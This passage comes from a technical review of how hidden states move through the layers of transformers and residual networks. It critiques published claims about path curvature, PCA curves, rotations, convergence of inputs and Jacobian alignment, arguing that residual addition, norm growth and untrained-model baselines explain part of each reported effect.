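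Normalization alone can produce a high length-to-chord ratio. One example is a random walk whose state is rescaled to the same length after every step, with a cosine of 0.8 between neighbouring states. Its ratio is about 5.6 for 12 layers and 10.8 for 24, close to the measured values for the two BERT models. Its turns average 96 degrees, so most of them wouldn't count as sharp. BERT base fits this pattern particularly well, because its ratio is high but 96% of its turns lie between 80 and 100 degrees.

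The turning angles are better evidence, at least in the large models. In BERT large, flat turns outnumber sharp ones five to one, so consecutive updates often point partly in the same direction. This is less unusual than it looks against the null, where steps can point anywhere in the full space. If updates varied in only 50 dimensions, 22% of random turns would be flat or sharp, but the two kinds would be equally common. The words also pass through the same layers, so the 2,300 turns in BERT large are not independent of each other, whereas the random paths are. Without an untrained BERT for comparison, it isn't clear how much of the alignment is learned.

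The statistical tests also don't fully support the claim that every model has more crooked paths. The small version of DeBERTa-v3 had a ratio 0.10 below that of the random paths, with a p-value of 1.00, although the accompanying text reports that all p-values are below 0.005.

Another experiment compares the path of an ambiguous word such as "bank" with and without a clarifying word such as "river". In BERT base, removing "river" from a sentence moved the path of "bank" by an average distance of 10.2 per layer, while removing "yesterday" from the end moved it by 4.5. Di Sipio and colleagues attribute the difference to meaning. But "river" comes before "bank", so removing it also moves "bank" one position to the left and changes its position embedding. The residual connections then carry that change into later layers. Replacing "river" with a neutral word that has the same number of tokens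 would keep the position of "bank" fixed.

### Why principal component plots look smooth

A path through thousands of dimensions is hard to picture, so researchers often plot only its first two principal components. These plots tend to show smooth, regular curves even when the path is random.

*PCA of high dimensional random walks with comparison to neural network training* (Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein, 2018) explains why. The paper is about how a network's weights move during training, but the mathematics applies to any path. If a path takes n independent random steps in a space with many more than n dimensions, the steps are nearly perpendicular, as in the orthogonal-update baseline. If the steps also have length 1, the squared distance between the states after s and t steps is about |s − t|, the number of steps between them. The shape of a principal component plot depends only on these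 distances, so all such random walks have nearly the same plot, whatever distribution the steps come from.

For a long walk, the position along component k after t steps is proportional to

cos(πkt/n)

and the component accounts for a share 6/(π²k²) of the total variance. That is 61% for the first component, 15% for the second and 7% for the third. Along the first component, the path moves from one extreme to the other in half a cosine wave. Along the second, it goes out and comes back. Plotting the two against each other gives a parabola, because cos 2x = 2cos²x − 1. Other pairs of components give other members of the same family, called Lissajous curves.

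Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein checked this with a random walk of 1,000 steps in 10,000 dimensions. The plotted path followed the predicted curves closely, although each step was independent of the others. In such a walk, a step of length 1 moves the path by at most 0.045 along the first component. The path still makes right-angle turns, but they are spread over hundreds of components that the plot leaves out.

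A transformer easily meets the condition of having many more dimensions than steps. Even in a model with only 32 layers, if the updates are perpendicular and equal in length, the first principal component accounts for 61% of the variance. If the updates also share a constant drift, the first component of a long walk follows the drift, and the others look like the components of a walk without drift. A smooth arc in a principal component plot is therefore weak evidence of smooth processing, and its turning points needn't mark stages of computation.

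Neuroscientists have encountered the same problem with recordings of brain activity. *Why the simplest explanation isn't always the best* (Dyer and Kording, 2023) discusses Maxwell Shinn's work on "phantom oscillations", wave-like components that principal component analysis produces from data that merely changes smoothly. It also warns that jPCA, a related method for finding rotations, can find them where none exist. *Analysis of neuronal ensemble activity reveals the pitfalls and shortcomings of rotation dynamics* (Lebedev, Ossadtchi and colleagues, 2019) re-examines data behind a claim that rotations are a fundamental form of processing in the brain, and finds that rotations appear whenever neurons reach peak activity in a consistent order.

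### Rotations and recovery in Llama 3.1 8B

Fernando and Guitchounts (2025), in *Transformer Dynamics*, brought this kind of analysis from neuroscience to Llama 3.1 8B. They recorded the residual stream at the last token of 1,000 short Wikipedia passages, before each attention sublayer and before each MLP. This gave 64 states per passage, each with 4,096 entries, and they call the entries units.

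Across passages, most units correlate strongly with their own value at the next sublayer, above 0.8 even in the earliest layers. The residual connection adds each update to the old value, so it carries every coordinate forward, whichever set of coordinates one chooses. This can explain the continuity, which Fernando and Guitchounts find surprising because individual coordinates have no special status in the residual stream. If a unit's update is uncorrelated with its old value, a correlation of 0.8 still allows the update's standard deviation to be three quarters of the old value's.

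For their best-known result, they plotted each unit's value against its rate of change from one sublayer to the next and counted how many full rotations the curve made. The average was 10.74, compared with about zero when they shuffled the layers. They liken the pattern to unstable periodic orbits, a concept from chaos theory.

However, plots of this kind almost always turn clockwise. The curve moves right in the upper half of the plot, where the rate of change is positive and the value is rising, and left in the lower half, where the value is falling. Even a value that goes up and down at random will therefore trace a curve that keeps circling clockwise. If a unit takes independent, normally distributed steps of equal variance, and its rate of change at each sublayer is estimated from the states on either side, the direction of the curve changes by 0.177 rotations per sublayer on average.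 With 64 states there are 62 changes of direction, which add up to 11.0 rotations, almost exactly the number in Llama.

The shuffled control could not have revealed this. It appears to have kept each value paired with its original rate of change and permuted only the order of the points. Each order is then as likely as its reverse, which rotates in the opposite direction, so the average rotation is close to zero for any data, including a random walk.

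Fernando and Guitchounts also tested whether the layers return a disturbed stream to its usual path. For one prompt, they replaced the state at a given layer with points from a grid in the plane of the first two principal components. The paths stayed closer to the undisturbed one after replacements at layers 7, 15 and 23 than after replacements at layer 0 or 31. They conclude that the model may correct its own errors.

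Some of this recovery could be dilution. If the later updates stay the same, a disturbance shrinks relative to the growing stream. At GPT-2 XL's growth rate of 4.5% per layer, it falls to 52% of its initial relative size after 15 layers. The disturbed and undisturbed states point in increasingly similar directions, even though no layer has corrected the disturbance. A disturbance in the last layer has no later layers to dilute it. A disturbance at layer 0 replaces the token's embedding, which removes most of the model's information about the token.

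Dilution can't shorten the distance between the disturbed and undisturbed states, though, and Fernando and Guitchounts describe some disturbed states moving back towards their usual place in the plot almost immediately. That would require later updates that respond to the disturbance. Measuring the distance between the two states at every layer would separate this response from dilution, and repeating the experiment in an untrained model would show whether the response is learned.

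The same caution applies to a smaller experiment in which Aubry and colleagues added noise to the last token's embedding in Llama-3 8B. The noisy and clean versions were much less similar at the first layer than at the last. If the noise is perpendicular to the embedding and equally long, the cosine between the two versions starts at 0.71. If both versions then receive the same updates and the clean stream grows to five times its original length, the cosine rises to about 0.98.

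### The trajectory study of June 2026

Pandey and colleagues make broader claims about what the shape of a path can reveal. They studied GPT-2 small (12 layers), TinyLlama-1.1B (22 layers) and Qwen2.5-1.5B (28 layers). Their 150 prompts come in five groups of 30: words from three semantic categories, small variations in wording, analogies, multi-step reasoning, and ambiguous words in two different contexts. For most prompts they averaged the states of all tokens at each layer, so each of these paths describes a whole prompt.

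They compare the results with four controls. The first shuffles the category labels, and the second uses an untrained model. The third shuffles the layers before calculating the measures, and the fourth repeats the plots with different dimensionality reduction methods.

| Measure | GPT-2 | TinyLlama | Qwen2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average turning angle, reasoning (radians) | 0.78 | 0.83 | 0.71 |
| Average turning angle, wording variations (radians) | 0.31 | 0.29 | 0.27 |
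| Peak convergence index | 0.41 | 0.58 | 0.53 |
| Growth in distance between two senses of a word | 5.6-fold | 4.9-fold | 5.1-fold |

Pandey and colleagues interpret the larger turning angles for reasoning as a sign of more complex computation. The convergence index measures how much closer prompts from the same category are to each other than to other prompts. It rises in the middle and late layers, and shuffling the labels reduces it to about zero. The two senses of an ambiguous word begin to separate about a fifth of the way through the network.

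The remaining finding is that the layers divide into three phases. In GPT-2, the cosine similarity between neighbouring states is 0.35 to 0.55 in the first quarter of the layers, 0.70 to 0.85 in the middle half and 0.60 to 0.70 in the last quarter. In the untrained model, it stays above 0.92 at every layer. One would expect such high values when updates are short relative to the embedding, so the drop in similarity is the learned part.

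Other evidence supports a change near the output. *Suppressing Final Layer Hidden State Jumps in Transformer Pretraining* (2026) reports that the last layer tends to turn the state more than the middle layers do in all the architectures it examined. Perpendicular updates of equal length would turn the state less in the last layer than in the middle layers, so addition alone doesn't explain the final jump. The final normalization could contribute if the state is measured after it.

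The turning angles are harder to accept. Perpendicular updates would give an angle of 1.57 radians, so even the reasoning prompts would have very straight paths. In a 12-layer model, turns of 0.78 radians in unrelated directions would give a line-shape score of about 1.6, and turns of 0.31 radians would give 1.1, compared with a baseline of 3.5. Aubry and colleagues found paths that were nowhere near this straight on average across models. They followed individual tokens, whereas averaging over a prompt could make paths straighter by removing differences between tokens, but the effect would have to be very large to explain the difference.

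The angles are also hard to reconcile with the study's cosines. Geometrically, the state's direction can turn in total by at most π radians more than the sum of the path's turning angles. For the wording variations in GPT-2, the 11 turning angles add up to 3.4 radians, so the state's direction can turn by at most 6.6 radians. But the reported cosines imply that it turns by at least 8.7. Both sets of numbers can be right only if the wording variations have much higher cosines than the ranges given for the model.

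Prompt length may also confound the comparison between prompt types. Reasoning prompts are probably longer than prompts such as "cat" or "a cat", and for some single-word prompts, Pandey and colleagues used the state of that word instead of an average. The very long vector at the first position has more influence on the average in short prompts, so turning angles could vary with prompt length even if the model did nothing special when reasoning. The differences between prompt types fell below 0.05 radians in the untrained model, but that doesn't rule out an effect of prompt length, because the long first vector develops during training. Matching the prompts for length and leaving out the first position would be a better test.

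The result on ambiguous words is not usable as evidence until the authors explain which of the reported values are real. The figure's caption describes a 6.5-fold separation "in mock data", while the text gives 5.6-fold for GPT-2. The distances in the text, 0.11 at the start and 0.67 at the end, give 6.1-fold. The same figure also shows the distance between two uses of an unambiguous word staying flat through all layers, which is surprising if the contexts differ, since attention should add different information to the two copies.

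The abstract says that all four effects vanish under the shuffled-layer and untrained controls, but the conclusion says that they survive shuffling and the other controls. The paper reports untrained results for only two of the effects, the turning angles and the three phases. For the other two, convergence and ambiguous words, the controls are shuffled layers and either shuffled labels or unambiguous words.

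### Shuffled layers, random directions and untrained weights

Shuffling the layers is the least useful of these controls for detecting the effect of addition, because it also destroys the smoothness of a random walk. For example, a path of 32 perpendicular steps of length 1 has a total length of 32 and turns 90 degrees between steps. Shuffling its states can place states that were many steps apart next to each other, which raises the length to about 100 and the average turn to about 120 degrees.

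Shuffling also removes any steady trend with depth, whatever caused it. Convergence no longer rises after shuffling, and Pandey and colleagues treat this as confirmation that the order of the layers matters. But order matters in a random walk too, because each state contains all the earlier steps.

| Null | What it preserves | What it removes | Result for a random walk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shuffled layers | The set of states | Their order | Large difference from the null |
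| Random step directions | The length of each update | Alignment between updates | No difference beyond chance |
| Untrained weights | The architecture | Everything learned, including update lengths | Usually little difference in turning angles |

The most direct test for alignment between updates uses a null model with random step directions, as Di Sipio and colleagues did. For Pre-LN models, this null is the orthogonal-update baseline with the measured update lengths. For Post-LN models, it also needs a normalization after every step. To get reliable p-values, one could draw a random rotation for each layer and apply it to all tokens' updates in that layer. This would preserve the similarity between different tokens' updates, so that 100 words passing through the same layers would no longer count as 100 independent tests.

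An untrained model includes effects that the random-direction null leaves out, such as attention's averaging and the fact that all layers read nearly the same stream. But its update lengths differ from the trained model's. The line-shape score and the turning angle don't depend directly on these lengths, so they are safer for this comparison than the length-to-chord ratio. Straightness that exceeds both nulls must come from training, but it could still reflect a constant vector that many layers add to every token.

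## Convergence of different inputs and straightening of sentences

Researchers also compare the states of different inputs at a single layer. If inputs of the same kind move closer together with depth, that doesn't by itself show that the model has recognized what they have in common. The residual connection affects how fast their similarity changes, even though it adds each input's update only to that input's own stream and so can't mix inputs. Norm growth also distorts any comparison based on distance.

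### Distances and angles between inputs

If two states have the same norm R and a cosine similarity of ρ, the distance between them is

R · √(2(1 − ρ))

Suppose the norm R of both states grows from 10 to 50 over the layers while their cosine similarity ρ rises from 0.2 to 0.6. The angle between the states shrinks from 78 to 53 degrees, but the distance between them grows from 13 to 45.

In Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and Pythia-6.9B, Schulte and Rügamer measured how far the last-token states of 10,000 prompts lie from their nearest neighbours. These distances grew with depth, mainly because the vectors became longer. They followed much the same curve as the norms, while the average cosine similarity between prompts hardly changed.

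Angles avoid this problem, but they can shrink without any learning. Suppose a layer adds updates with update ratio r to both states. If the two updates have a cosine of q with each other and are perpendicular to both states, the new cosine between the states is

(ρ + r²q) / (1 + r²)

The cosine between two states after a layer is a weighted average of their cosine before it and the cosine between their updates. Inputs therefore converge whenever the updates are more alike than the states the layer receives, which can happen in a layer with random weights.

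### Contraction in untrained transformers

Li, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Transformers Are Born Biased*, gave an untrained 12-layer GPT-2 2,000 sequences of 1,024 random tokens and compared the states at the last position. The average cosine similarity between the states of these unrelated sequences rose with depth. As a result, untrained models tend to predict the same few tokens whatever the input. In a version with 1.2 billion parameters, one token out of about 50,000 was the top prediction for 10.2% of the sequences.

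To find what causes the contraction, Li and colleagues replaced the embeddings with random vectors and built versions of the model with only MLPs or only attention. The final cosine similarity between sequences was 0.46 in the full model, 0.25 with only MLPs, and 0.0001 with only attention, which is indistinguishable from zero. The MLPs start the contraction and attention strengthens it.

The MLPs do this because their activation functions treat positive and negative numbers differently. ReLU, the simplest, replaces negative numbers with zero. Its outputs have no negative entries, so no two of them can point in opposite directions. For a very wide random ReLU layer without normalization or a residual connection, a cosine of ρ between two inputs becomes

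g(ρ) = (√(1 − ρ²) + (π − arccos ρ) · ρ) / π

With ReLU and random weights, the cosine similarity between unrelated inputs rises from 0 to 1/π (about 0.32) after one layer, 0.49 after two and 0.90 after 12, approaching 1. With tanh, which is symmetric around zero, it stays at 0.

GPT-2 uses GELU, a smooth function similar to ReLU that is almost a straight line near zero. Li and colleagues show that normalization brings out GELU's asymmetry by raising the standard deviation of its inputs from about 0.011 to 0.55. The effect is still weaker than with ReLU. At that input size, one random GELU layer gives unrelated inputs a cosine similarity of only about 0.11.

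Attention strengthens the contraction because, with its nearly equal weights at initialization, it outputs roughly the average of the T vectors it reads. Suppose these vectors have length 1 and have just passed through a ReLU layer, so that any two of them have a cosine of 1/π. The averages of two different sequences then have a dot product of 1/π, but each average has a squared length of only 1/T + (1 − 1/T)/π, because the unrelated parts largely cancel. Their cosine is

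T / (T + π − 1)

or 0.98 for 128 tokens, which matches the measured value. A second ReLU layer in place of attention gave 0.49. If the vectors have no shared part to begin with, averaging can't create one, which is why attention alone had no effect between sequences.

Li and colleagues describe the preference for certain tokens as robust across architectures, but its size varies widely. In a small untrained GPT-2, the favourite token came first for 2.6% to 6.8% of sequences. In an untrained Llama-2 with the same number of layers and width, it came first for 0.06% to 0.09%, compared with about 0.04% expected by chance.

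A likely reason is that Llama's MLP multiplies two projections of its input, and only one of them passes through an asymmetric function. With random weights, the other is negative as often as positive, so the products for unrelated inputs have no direction in common. Mistral, Qwen and Gemma models also use this kind of gated MLP. Unrelated inputs may therefore converge only weakly in untrained versions of many current models, and an untrained GPT-2 would be a poor control for any of them.

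Training doesn't completely erase the initial bias. After training small models on about 10 billion tokens, Li and colleagues could still match each one to its random starting weights. Models that started from different weights did not match, even though they saw the same data in the same order. A direction shared by all inputs in a trained model may therefore come partly from its initialization.

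### How residual connections slow the contraction

Theorists studied this effect in simpler networks first. Jakub and Nica (2023), in *Depth Degeneracy in Neural Networks*, analyzed random fully connected ReLU networks without residual connections. If θ(l) is the angle between two inputs at layer l and n is the number of neurons per layer, then for small angles and wide layers

ln sin² θ(l+1) ≈ ln sin² θ(l) − (2/3π) · θ(l) − 2/n

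The middle term comes from the recurrence above and, acting alone, makes the angle shrink in proportion to 1/l. The last term comes from random fluctuations in layers of finite width and makes the angle shrink exponentially, roughly as e^(−l/n). This term is absent from infinite-width theory, but its effect in transformers is small. With 12 layers of width 768, it reduces the angle by less than 2%.

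Jakub and Nica also trained 45 small image classifiers of different shapes. Those with smaller predicted angles at initialization tended to be less accurate after training, which fits the idea that training is harder when a network barely separates different inputs.

*Mean Field Residual Networks* (Yang and Schoenholz, 2017) shows that in random tanh networks, the cosine between two inputs approaches a fixed value exponentially fast without residual connections, but only at a polynomial rate with them. Residual networks therefore retain differences between inputs over many more layers. The paper's model has no attention or normalization, and the change in rate doesn't hold for all networks, since very wide ReLU networks can contract at a polynomial rate even without residual connections.

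The weighted average above gives a more direct estimate. If the updates have cosine g(ρ), each residual layer changes the cosine by r²/(1 + r²) times as much as a plain ReLU layer would. For r = 0.2, the change is about 4% as large. Twelve such layers raise the cosine between unrelated inputs from 0 to 0.13, while twelve plain layers raise it to 0.90.

This protection is weaker when the starting vectors are short. In Li and colleagues' experiments, normalization stretched the initial vectors about 50-fold, so the first MLP's output was probably several times as long as the vector it was added to. From then on, the residual stream consisted mostly of MLP outputs, which already shared a direction.

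Within a sequence, the residual connection makes a larger difference. In a stack of attention layers with no residual connections or MLPs, all token vectors become proportional to one another, a failure called rank collapse. *On the Role of Hidden States of Modern Hopfield Network in Transformer* (2025) restates the theoretical result that the collapse is doubly exponential in depth, meaning the exponent itself grows exponentially. In a simulation with 32 tokens and six layers, *Rank, Head-Channel Non-Identifiability, and Symmetry Breaking* (2026) finds that the rank of the token matrix falls to 1 without residual connections and remains stable with them.

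These results depend on how evenly attention spreads its weights across tokens. *Two failure modes of deep transformers and how to avoid them* (2025) analyzes both rank collapse and the opposite problem, entropy collapse, in which attention concentrates on very few tokens.

### What a claim of learned convergence must show

Random layers can draw all inputs together, so convergence is evidence of learning only if inputs with related meanings converge more than inputs in general. Measuring this on vectors of length 1 removes the effect of norm growth.

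A direction shared by all inputs can also hide grouping. Suppose it accounts for a share s of every vector's squared length, and the remaining parts have a cosine of w within a category and b between categories. The full cosines are then s + (1 − s)w and s + (1 − s)b, which differ by (1 − s)(w − b). As s rises, both cosines rise and the difference shrinks, even if w and b stay the same. Subtracting the average over all inputs before rescaling corrects for this.

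A comparison with an untrained model is still necessary, because inputs with related meanings often share words. If two prompts have half their tokens in common and the other tokens are unrelated, the averages of their token vectors have a cosine similarity of 0.5 before the first layer. Attention with random weights computes similar averages. Shuffling the category labels, as Pandey and colleagues did for their convergence index, shows that the groups are real but not that the model learned them. To count as evidence of learning, the groups would have to be clearer in the trained model than in an untrained model with the same architecture and prompts.

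### Straighter paths from word to word

A different finding about inputs within a layer has a better claim to being learned. Hosseini and Fedorenko (2023), in *Large language models implicitly learn to straighten neural sentence trajectories*, treated the states of successive tokens in a sentence as points on a path. This path runs from word to word at a fixed depth, whereas the paths in the previous section followed one token through the layers. If x(k) is the state of token k, the steps are

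v(k) = x(k+1) − x(k)

and the curvature is the angle between consecutive steps, averaged over the sentence. Hosseini and Fedorenko suggest that a model might straighten this path so that it can predict the next state by continuing in the same direction.

Neither norm growth nor contraction towards a common direction can produce straightening. Making all vectors longer leaves the angles unchanged, and subtracting consecutive token vectors cancels any component shared by all tokens. The residual connection carries the arrangement of tokens forward from earlier layers, so it should tend to preserve their curvature.

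The chance value for the angle between consecutive steps is 120 degrees. If token vectors are perpendicular and have length 1, every step has length √2. Consecutive steps have a dot product of −1, because the first adds the token vector that the second subtracts, so their cosine is −1/2.

Attention could lower curvature even without training, so an untrained model is an important comparison. If the token vectors were unrelated and each state were the plain average of all those so far, every turn would be exactly 90 degrees. Using 8,408 sentences, Hosseini and Fedorenko found that curvature in GPT-2 XL fell by roughly 10 degrees between the first and middle layers, and for many sentences rose again towards the end. In an untrained GPT-2 XL, curvature showed no systematic change.

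The drop also depended on the amount of training data. A 12-layer GPT-2 trained on 1 million words showed almost no drop, and models trained on 10 million and 100 million words showed progressively larger drops. Training on a billion words did not further increase the drop relative to the first layer. Larger GPT-2 models straightened sentences more, and GPT-2 XL's own continuations of a three-token prompt had straighter paths than the original human-written ones.

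The very long vector at the first position may have enlarged the effect. The first step points almost directly away from it, which makes the first turn about 90 degrees instead of 120. In a ten-token sentence, which has eight turns, this lowers the average turn by nearly 4 degrees. The untrained model lacks the long vector, so comparing the two models doesn't correct for this.

The extrapolation explanation is also doubtful. In layer 20 of GPT-2 XL, most sentences still had an average curvature of roughly 100 to 120 degrees. When a turn is sharper than 90 degrees, extrapolating by repeating the last step predicts the next state less accurately than assuming the state stays the same.

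Hosseini and Fedorenko acknowledge that the straightening might instead arise because the states contain contextual information that changes slowly from word to word. A modest amount would be enough, since the curvature would be 110 degrees if the cosine between token vectors were 0.32 for neighbours and 0.1 for tokens two apart. Training would still have produced the straightening, but as a by-product of representing context.

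### Gemma-2-27B

Hosseini, Li and colleagues repeated the measurement on Gemma-2-27B in *Context Structure Reshapes the Representational Geometry of Language Models* (2026). In 600 narrative passages, straightening peaked in layers 15 to 25, and it was much weaker when they shuffled the tokens in each passage. They conclude that straightening is not an artifact of the architecture.

The comparison with shuffled text shows that the straightening depends on word order, since the weights and residual connections were the same in both conditions. But the comparison did not include an untrained Gemma. Neighbouring words in real text are related, so even random layers might affect real and shuffled passages somewhat differently.

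A second experiment changed only the context. Hosseini and colleagues assigned 36 common words to the points of a 6 × 6 grid and gave the model random walks over it, in which each step moved to a neighbouring word. With up to 1,024 tokens of context, the model learned to favour valid neighbours. In the middle layers, new five-word walks then followed paths that were 0.75 standard deviations straighter than early in the context.

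The effect also appeared with a hidden grid, where each point could produce any of four words. It extended to pairs of words that had never appeared next to each other in the context but whose points were neighbours. The weights stayed fixed, so the change must have come from what the model computed from its context.

However, these results count against extrapolation. In a random walk, the last move barely predicts the direction of the next. If the states took on the layout of the grid, the turns would average about 90 degrees, well below the 120 degrees expected if the states were unrelated vectors, and the path would look straighter without being any easier to extrapolate.

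Straightening also does not track success on other tasks. Hosseini and colleagues gave the model series of questions and answers, such as countries and their capitals, and analyzed sequences that it completed correctly. With more examples, the path became straighter over the fixed formatting between question and answer but not over the answer itself. In a set of riddles, the path over the answer became less straight. They conclude that models use different mechanisms for different tasks, only some of which straighten the path.

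### Curvature and next-token uncertainty

King, Fedorenko and Hosseini (2026), in *Representational Curvature Modulates Behavioral Uncertainty in Large Language Models*, tested whether curvature is related to the model's uncertainty about the next token. They measured uncertainty by entropy, which is low when a few tokens get nearly all the probability. For each token, they averaged the three preceding turns. They left out the start of each text, which avoided the long first vector. In GPT-2 XL, curvature still fell to a minimum around layer 23 of 48, so the first vector can't explain the whole decline.

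Curvature correlated positively with entropy, most clearly in the middle layers, but the correlation peaked at about 0.15, so curvature accounts for at most about 2% of the variation in entropy.

In Pythia-2.8B checkpoints, the relationship between curvature and entropy develops early in training. At initialization, curvature was high in every layer and barely predicted entropy. After 0.7% of training, or about 2 billion tokens, curvature had dropped in the early and middle layers, and its correlation with entropy had risen sharply. The checkpoint at initialization adds an untrained comparison for a second architecture.

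To test for a causal effect, King and colleagues moved one token's state in a middle layer by 20% of the distance to the next token's state. They did this 300 times per token and checked whether changes in curvature were related to changes in entropy. They found a reliable relationship when they moved the state in directions taken from the text's own recent steps, and the effect was largest in the plane of the last two steps. Random directions and the main directions of variation in the model's states showed no reliable relationship.

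The contrast is less informative than it seems. For small pushes, only the part that lies in the plane of the recent steps changes the curvature. A random push in GPT-2 XL's 1,600 dimensions lies almost entirely outside that plane, and its other effects on entropy could hide any effect of curvature. The positive result is more informative because the relationship had to go in the same direction for most tokens. But a push within the plane also changes how similar the state is to those of the preceding words, and that change, rather than curvature, may have affected the entropy.

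King and colleagues also trained 12-layer GPT-2 models with a penalty on curvature in layers 7 and 8. Compared with models trained without the penalty, these had slightly lower entropy on all three test datasets and about the same validation loss. Rewarding curvature raised entropy on two of the three datasets. The comparison included only sentences whose curvature had changed in the intended direction in both cases, so it probably overstates the average effect. Lower entropy with similar loss means the straighter models were more confident but did not predict better.

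### Intrinsic dimension across depth

Intrinsic dimension is the number of coordinates needed to describe where the states of different inputs lie. Estimates of it usually rise in the early layers and fall in later ones. Researchers have also attributed this pattern to learned processing, and some interpret the peak as a phase of abstraction.

Schulte and Rügamer prove that the true dimension cannot rise from one layer to the next. Each layer can stretch the distance between two nearby inputs only by a limited amount, and no map with this property can increase dimension. In a language model, the true dimension is zero at every layer, because a finite vocabulary allows only separate points. The estimates must therefore reflect something other than the true dimension.

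The common estimators compare each input's distances to its nearest neighbours and give a higher dimension when these distances are more nearly equal. The estimates follow the entropy of the variance much more closely than they follow the average cosines or the norms. This entropy is high when the variance is spread over many directions and low when a few directions dominate. Schulte and Rügamer considered whether prompts spread out by becoming more nearly perpendicular with depth, but the average cosines stay flat, which rules this out as the main cause. The norms rise as the distances grow, but lengthening every vector by the same factor would leave the ratios between distances unchanged, so the rise in norms can't fully explain the estimates either.

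Adding updates could by itself produce some of the rise in estimated dimension. Suppose an input's two nearest neighbours are at distances of 1 and 1.2, which gives an estimated dimension of about 5. If unrelated updates add 3 to both squared distances, the new distances are 2 and 2.11, and the estimate rises to 19. Real updates are more related than this, especially for similar inputs. Schulte and Rügamer used only pretrained language models, so their results don't show whether the same rise occurs in untrained ones.

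## Alignment of weights and Jacobians across layers

Layers can resemble each other in how they respond to a state as well as in the states they pass on. The similarity in their responses can't come from the residual addition alone, which carries states from one layer to the next but not weights. An untrained model shouldn't have this similarity either, because its layers have independent random weights. It has to develop during training, and several experiments suggest that much of it develops only in networks with residual connections.

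### Singular vectors

Every matrix has a set of perpendicular input directions that it maps to perpendicular output directions, scaling each by its own factor. The input directions are the right singular vectors (v), the output directions are the left singular vectors (u), and the factors are the singular values. For example, the matrix that maps (x, y) to (3y, x) maps (0, 1) to (3, 0). Its leading right singular vector v₁ is therefore (0, 1), its leading left singular vector u₁ is (1, 0), and its largest singular value is 3.

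For a weight matrix that reads from the residual stream, v₁ is the direction it responds to most strongly. For a matrix that writes to the stream, u₁ is the direction of its strongest output. Flipping the signs of u₁ and v₁ together leaves the matrix unchanged, so comparisons between layers use the absolute value of the cosine.

Jacobians also have singular vectors, but comparing the full Jacobians of two layers would exaggerate their similarity, because both contain the identity matrix. The alignment studies below leave out the identity and compare the Jacobians of the layer updates, called update Jacobians here.

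### Residual Alignment in image networks

Li and Papyan (2023), in *Residual Alignment*, studied residual networks (ResNets) trained to classify images. They computed the update Jacobian of each block, the part of the network that one residual connection spans, and found four regularities:

- An input's states at successive blocks lie on a straight line, at equal distances.
- The leading singular vectors of different blocks' update Jacobians match, and the left ones also match the right ones.
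- In fully connected networks, the rank of each update Jacobian is at most the number of classes.
- The largest singular value of block i is roughly 1/i.

The last three regularities imply the first, at least for two classes and exactly linear blocks. In that case, block i multiplies the state's component along one shared direction by 1 + 1/i and leaves the rest unchanged. The factors are 2, 3/2, 4/3 and so on, so a component that starts at 1 grows to 2, then 3, then 4, and every block adds the same vector.

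The alignment was absent at initialization. Li and Papyan tested whether it depends on residual connections by training eight-block networks with and without them. They used eight blocks because 16-block networks without residual connections failed to converge. Without residual connections, the singular vectors of different blocks did not match. Stochastic depth, which skips random blocks during training, strengthened the alignment in a network with residual connections.

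A simplified model suggests why the connections matter. It treats the update Jacobians as matrices that training can set freely. For an input x, a final classifier w and two blocks, the output is

wᵀ(I + J₂)(I + J₁)x = wᵀx + wᵀJ₁x + wᵀJ₂x + wᵀJ₂J₁x

Training pushes this output up for the correct class, while a penalty keeps the matrices small. The terms with a single J are largest when both blocks respond to the direction of x and write in the direction of w. The last term is largest when J₂ responds to the direction in which J₁ writes. One direction shared by x, w and both blocks satisfies all these conditions, and Li and Papyan prove that the model has an optimum of this kind. Without the identity matrices, only wᵀJ₂J₁x remains. The first block can then write in any direction, as long as the second responds to it, so the two blocks need not share a direction.

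The model doesn't reproduce everything observed, because its optimum has equal singular values in all blocks, which would space the states exponentially. Li and Papyan observed growth like this at the boundary between classes, whereas the four regularities hold on training images.

A network without residual connections might also lack alignment because it learned less. Thakur and Khoury (2026), in *Training Leaves Traces*, address this objection for a related pattern within blocks. They multiply a block's output weights by its input weights, ignoring the nonlinearity between them, to get a matrix that maps the residual stream to itself. In trained residual networks, this matrix contains an unusually large multiple of the identity, and the multiple is most often negative. The pattern is strong enough to show which input and output matrices belong to the same block.

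In a 24-layer residual network, this method paired 100% of the matrices correctly. In a network without residual connections, it paired 3%, which is chance level. The two networks reached similar losses, so failure to learn can't explain the difference. Before training, pairing accuracy was also at chance under seven initialization schemes. After training, it reached 93% to 100% under every scheme that converged.

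Thakur and Khoury suggest that the input and output weights of a block receive correlated gradients because together they make one correction to the residual stream. Shuffling the output-weight gradients between blocks reduced the pattern by 68%. This supports their explanation, which they call plausible but not proven.

### Jacobian coupling in language models

Aubry and colleagues found a similar alignment in more than 30 trained language models. To compare two layers, they take the K leading singular vectors of one layer's update Jacobian, as the columns of U′ and V′, and apply them to the update Jacobian J of the other:

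A = U′ᵀ J V′

coupling = 1 − ‖A − S‖ / (s₁ + … + s_K)

Here s₁ to s_K are the largest singular values of J, and S is the diagonal matrix that contains them. If both layers have the same leading singular vectors in the same order, A equals S and the coupling is 1.

In trained models, A has a visible diagonal even when the layers are different, whereas in untrained models it has one only when a layer is compared with itself. In Pythia-6.9B and Pythia-12B, coupling was low at first and increased throughout training, most strongly between neighbouring layers. The largest singular values had no consistent trend with depth, unlike in ResNets, and the paths were less straight than in ResNets by the line-shape score.

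Models with higher average coupling did better on benchmarks (R² of about 0.8), and coupling predicted the scores better than parameter count, number of layers or width did. Aubry and colleagues hypothesize that simpler trajectories help models generalize, but longer or better training could raise both coupling and scores without either affecting the other. They found a higher R² of 0.93 in small vision transformers, but those data points are checkpoints from three training runs, and both coupling and accuracy rise during training.

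The coupling formula itself may contribute to the correlation between coupling and benchmark scores across models. If two layers have unrelated singular vectors, A is close to zero, but with K equal singular values the coupling is 1 − 1/√K, or 0.68 when K is 10. In the benchmark comparison, K is a tenth of the model's width, so unrelated layers would have a coupling of 0.89 in the smallest GPT-2, which has a width of 768, and 0.97 in a model with a width of 8,192. Unequal singular values would lower both numbers. Since wider models also tend to do better on benchmarks, each model's coupling needs a baseline computed with randomly rotated singular vectors. This problem doesn't affect the contrast between trained and untrained models in the plots of A.

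All of these language models had residual connections, so the experiment can't show that coupling depends on them. The evidence for that dependence comes from ResNets and from experiments with small networks.

### How gradients make neighbouring weights alike

*Why Geometric Continuity Emerges in Deep Neural Networks* looks at the weights themselves. It defines geometric continuity as the average absolute cosine between the leading singular vectors of neighbouring layers' weight matrices. The main experiments use a 16-layer network of width 256 that classifies handwritten digits. Each layer computes

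h(l+1) = h(l) + act(W h(l))

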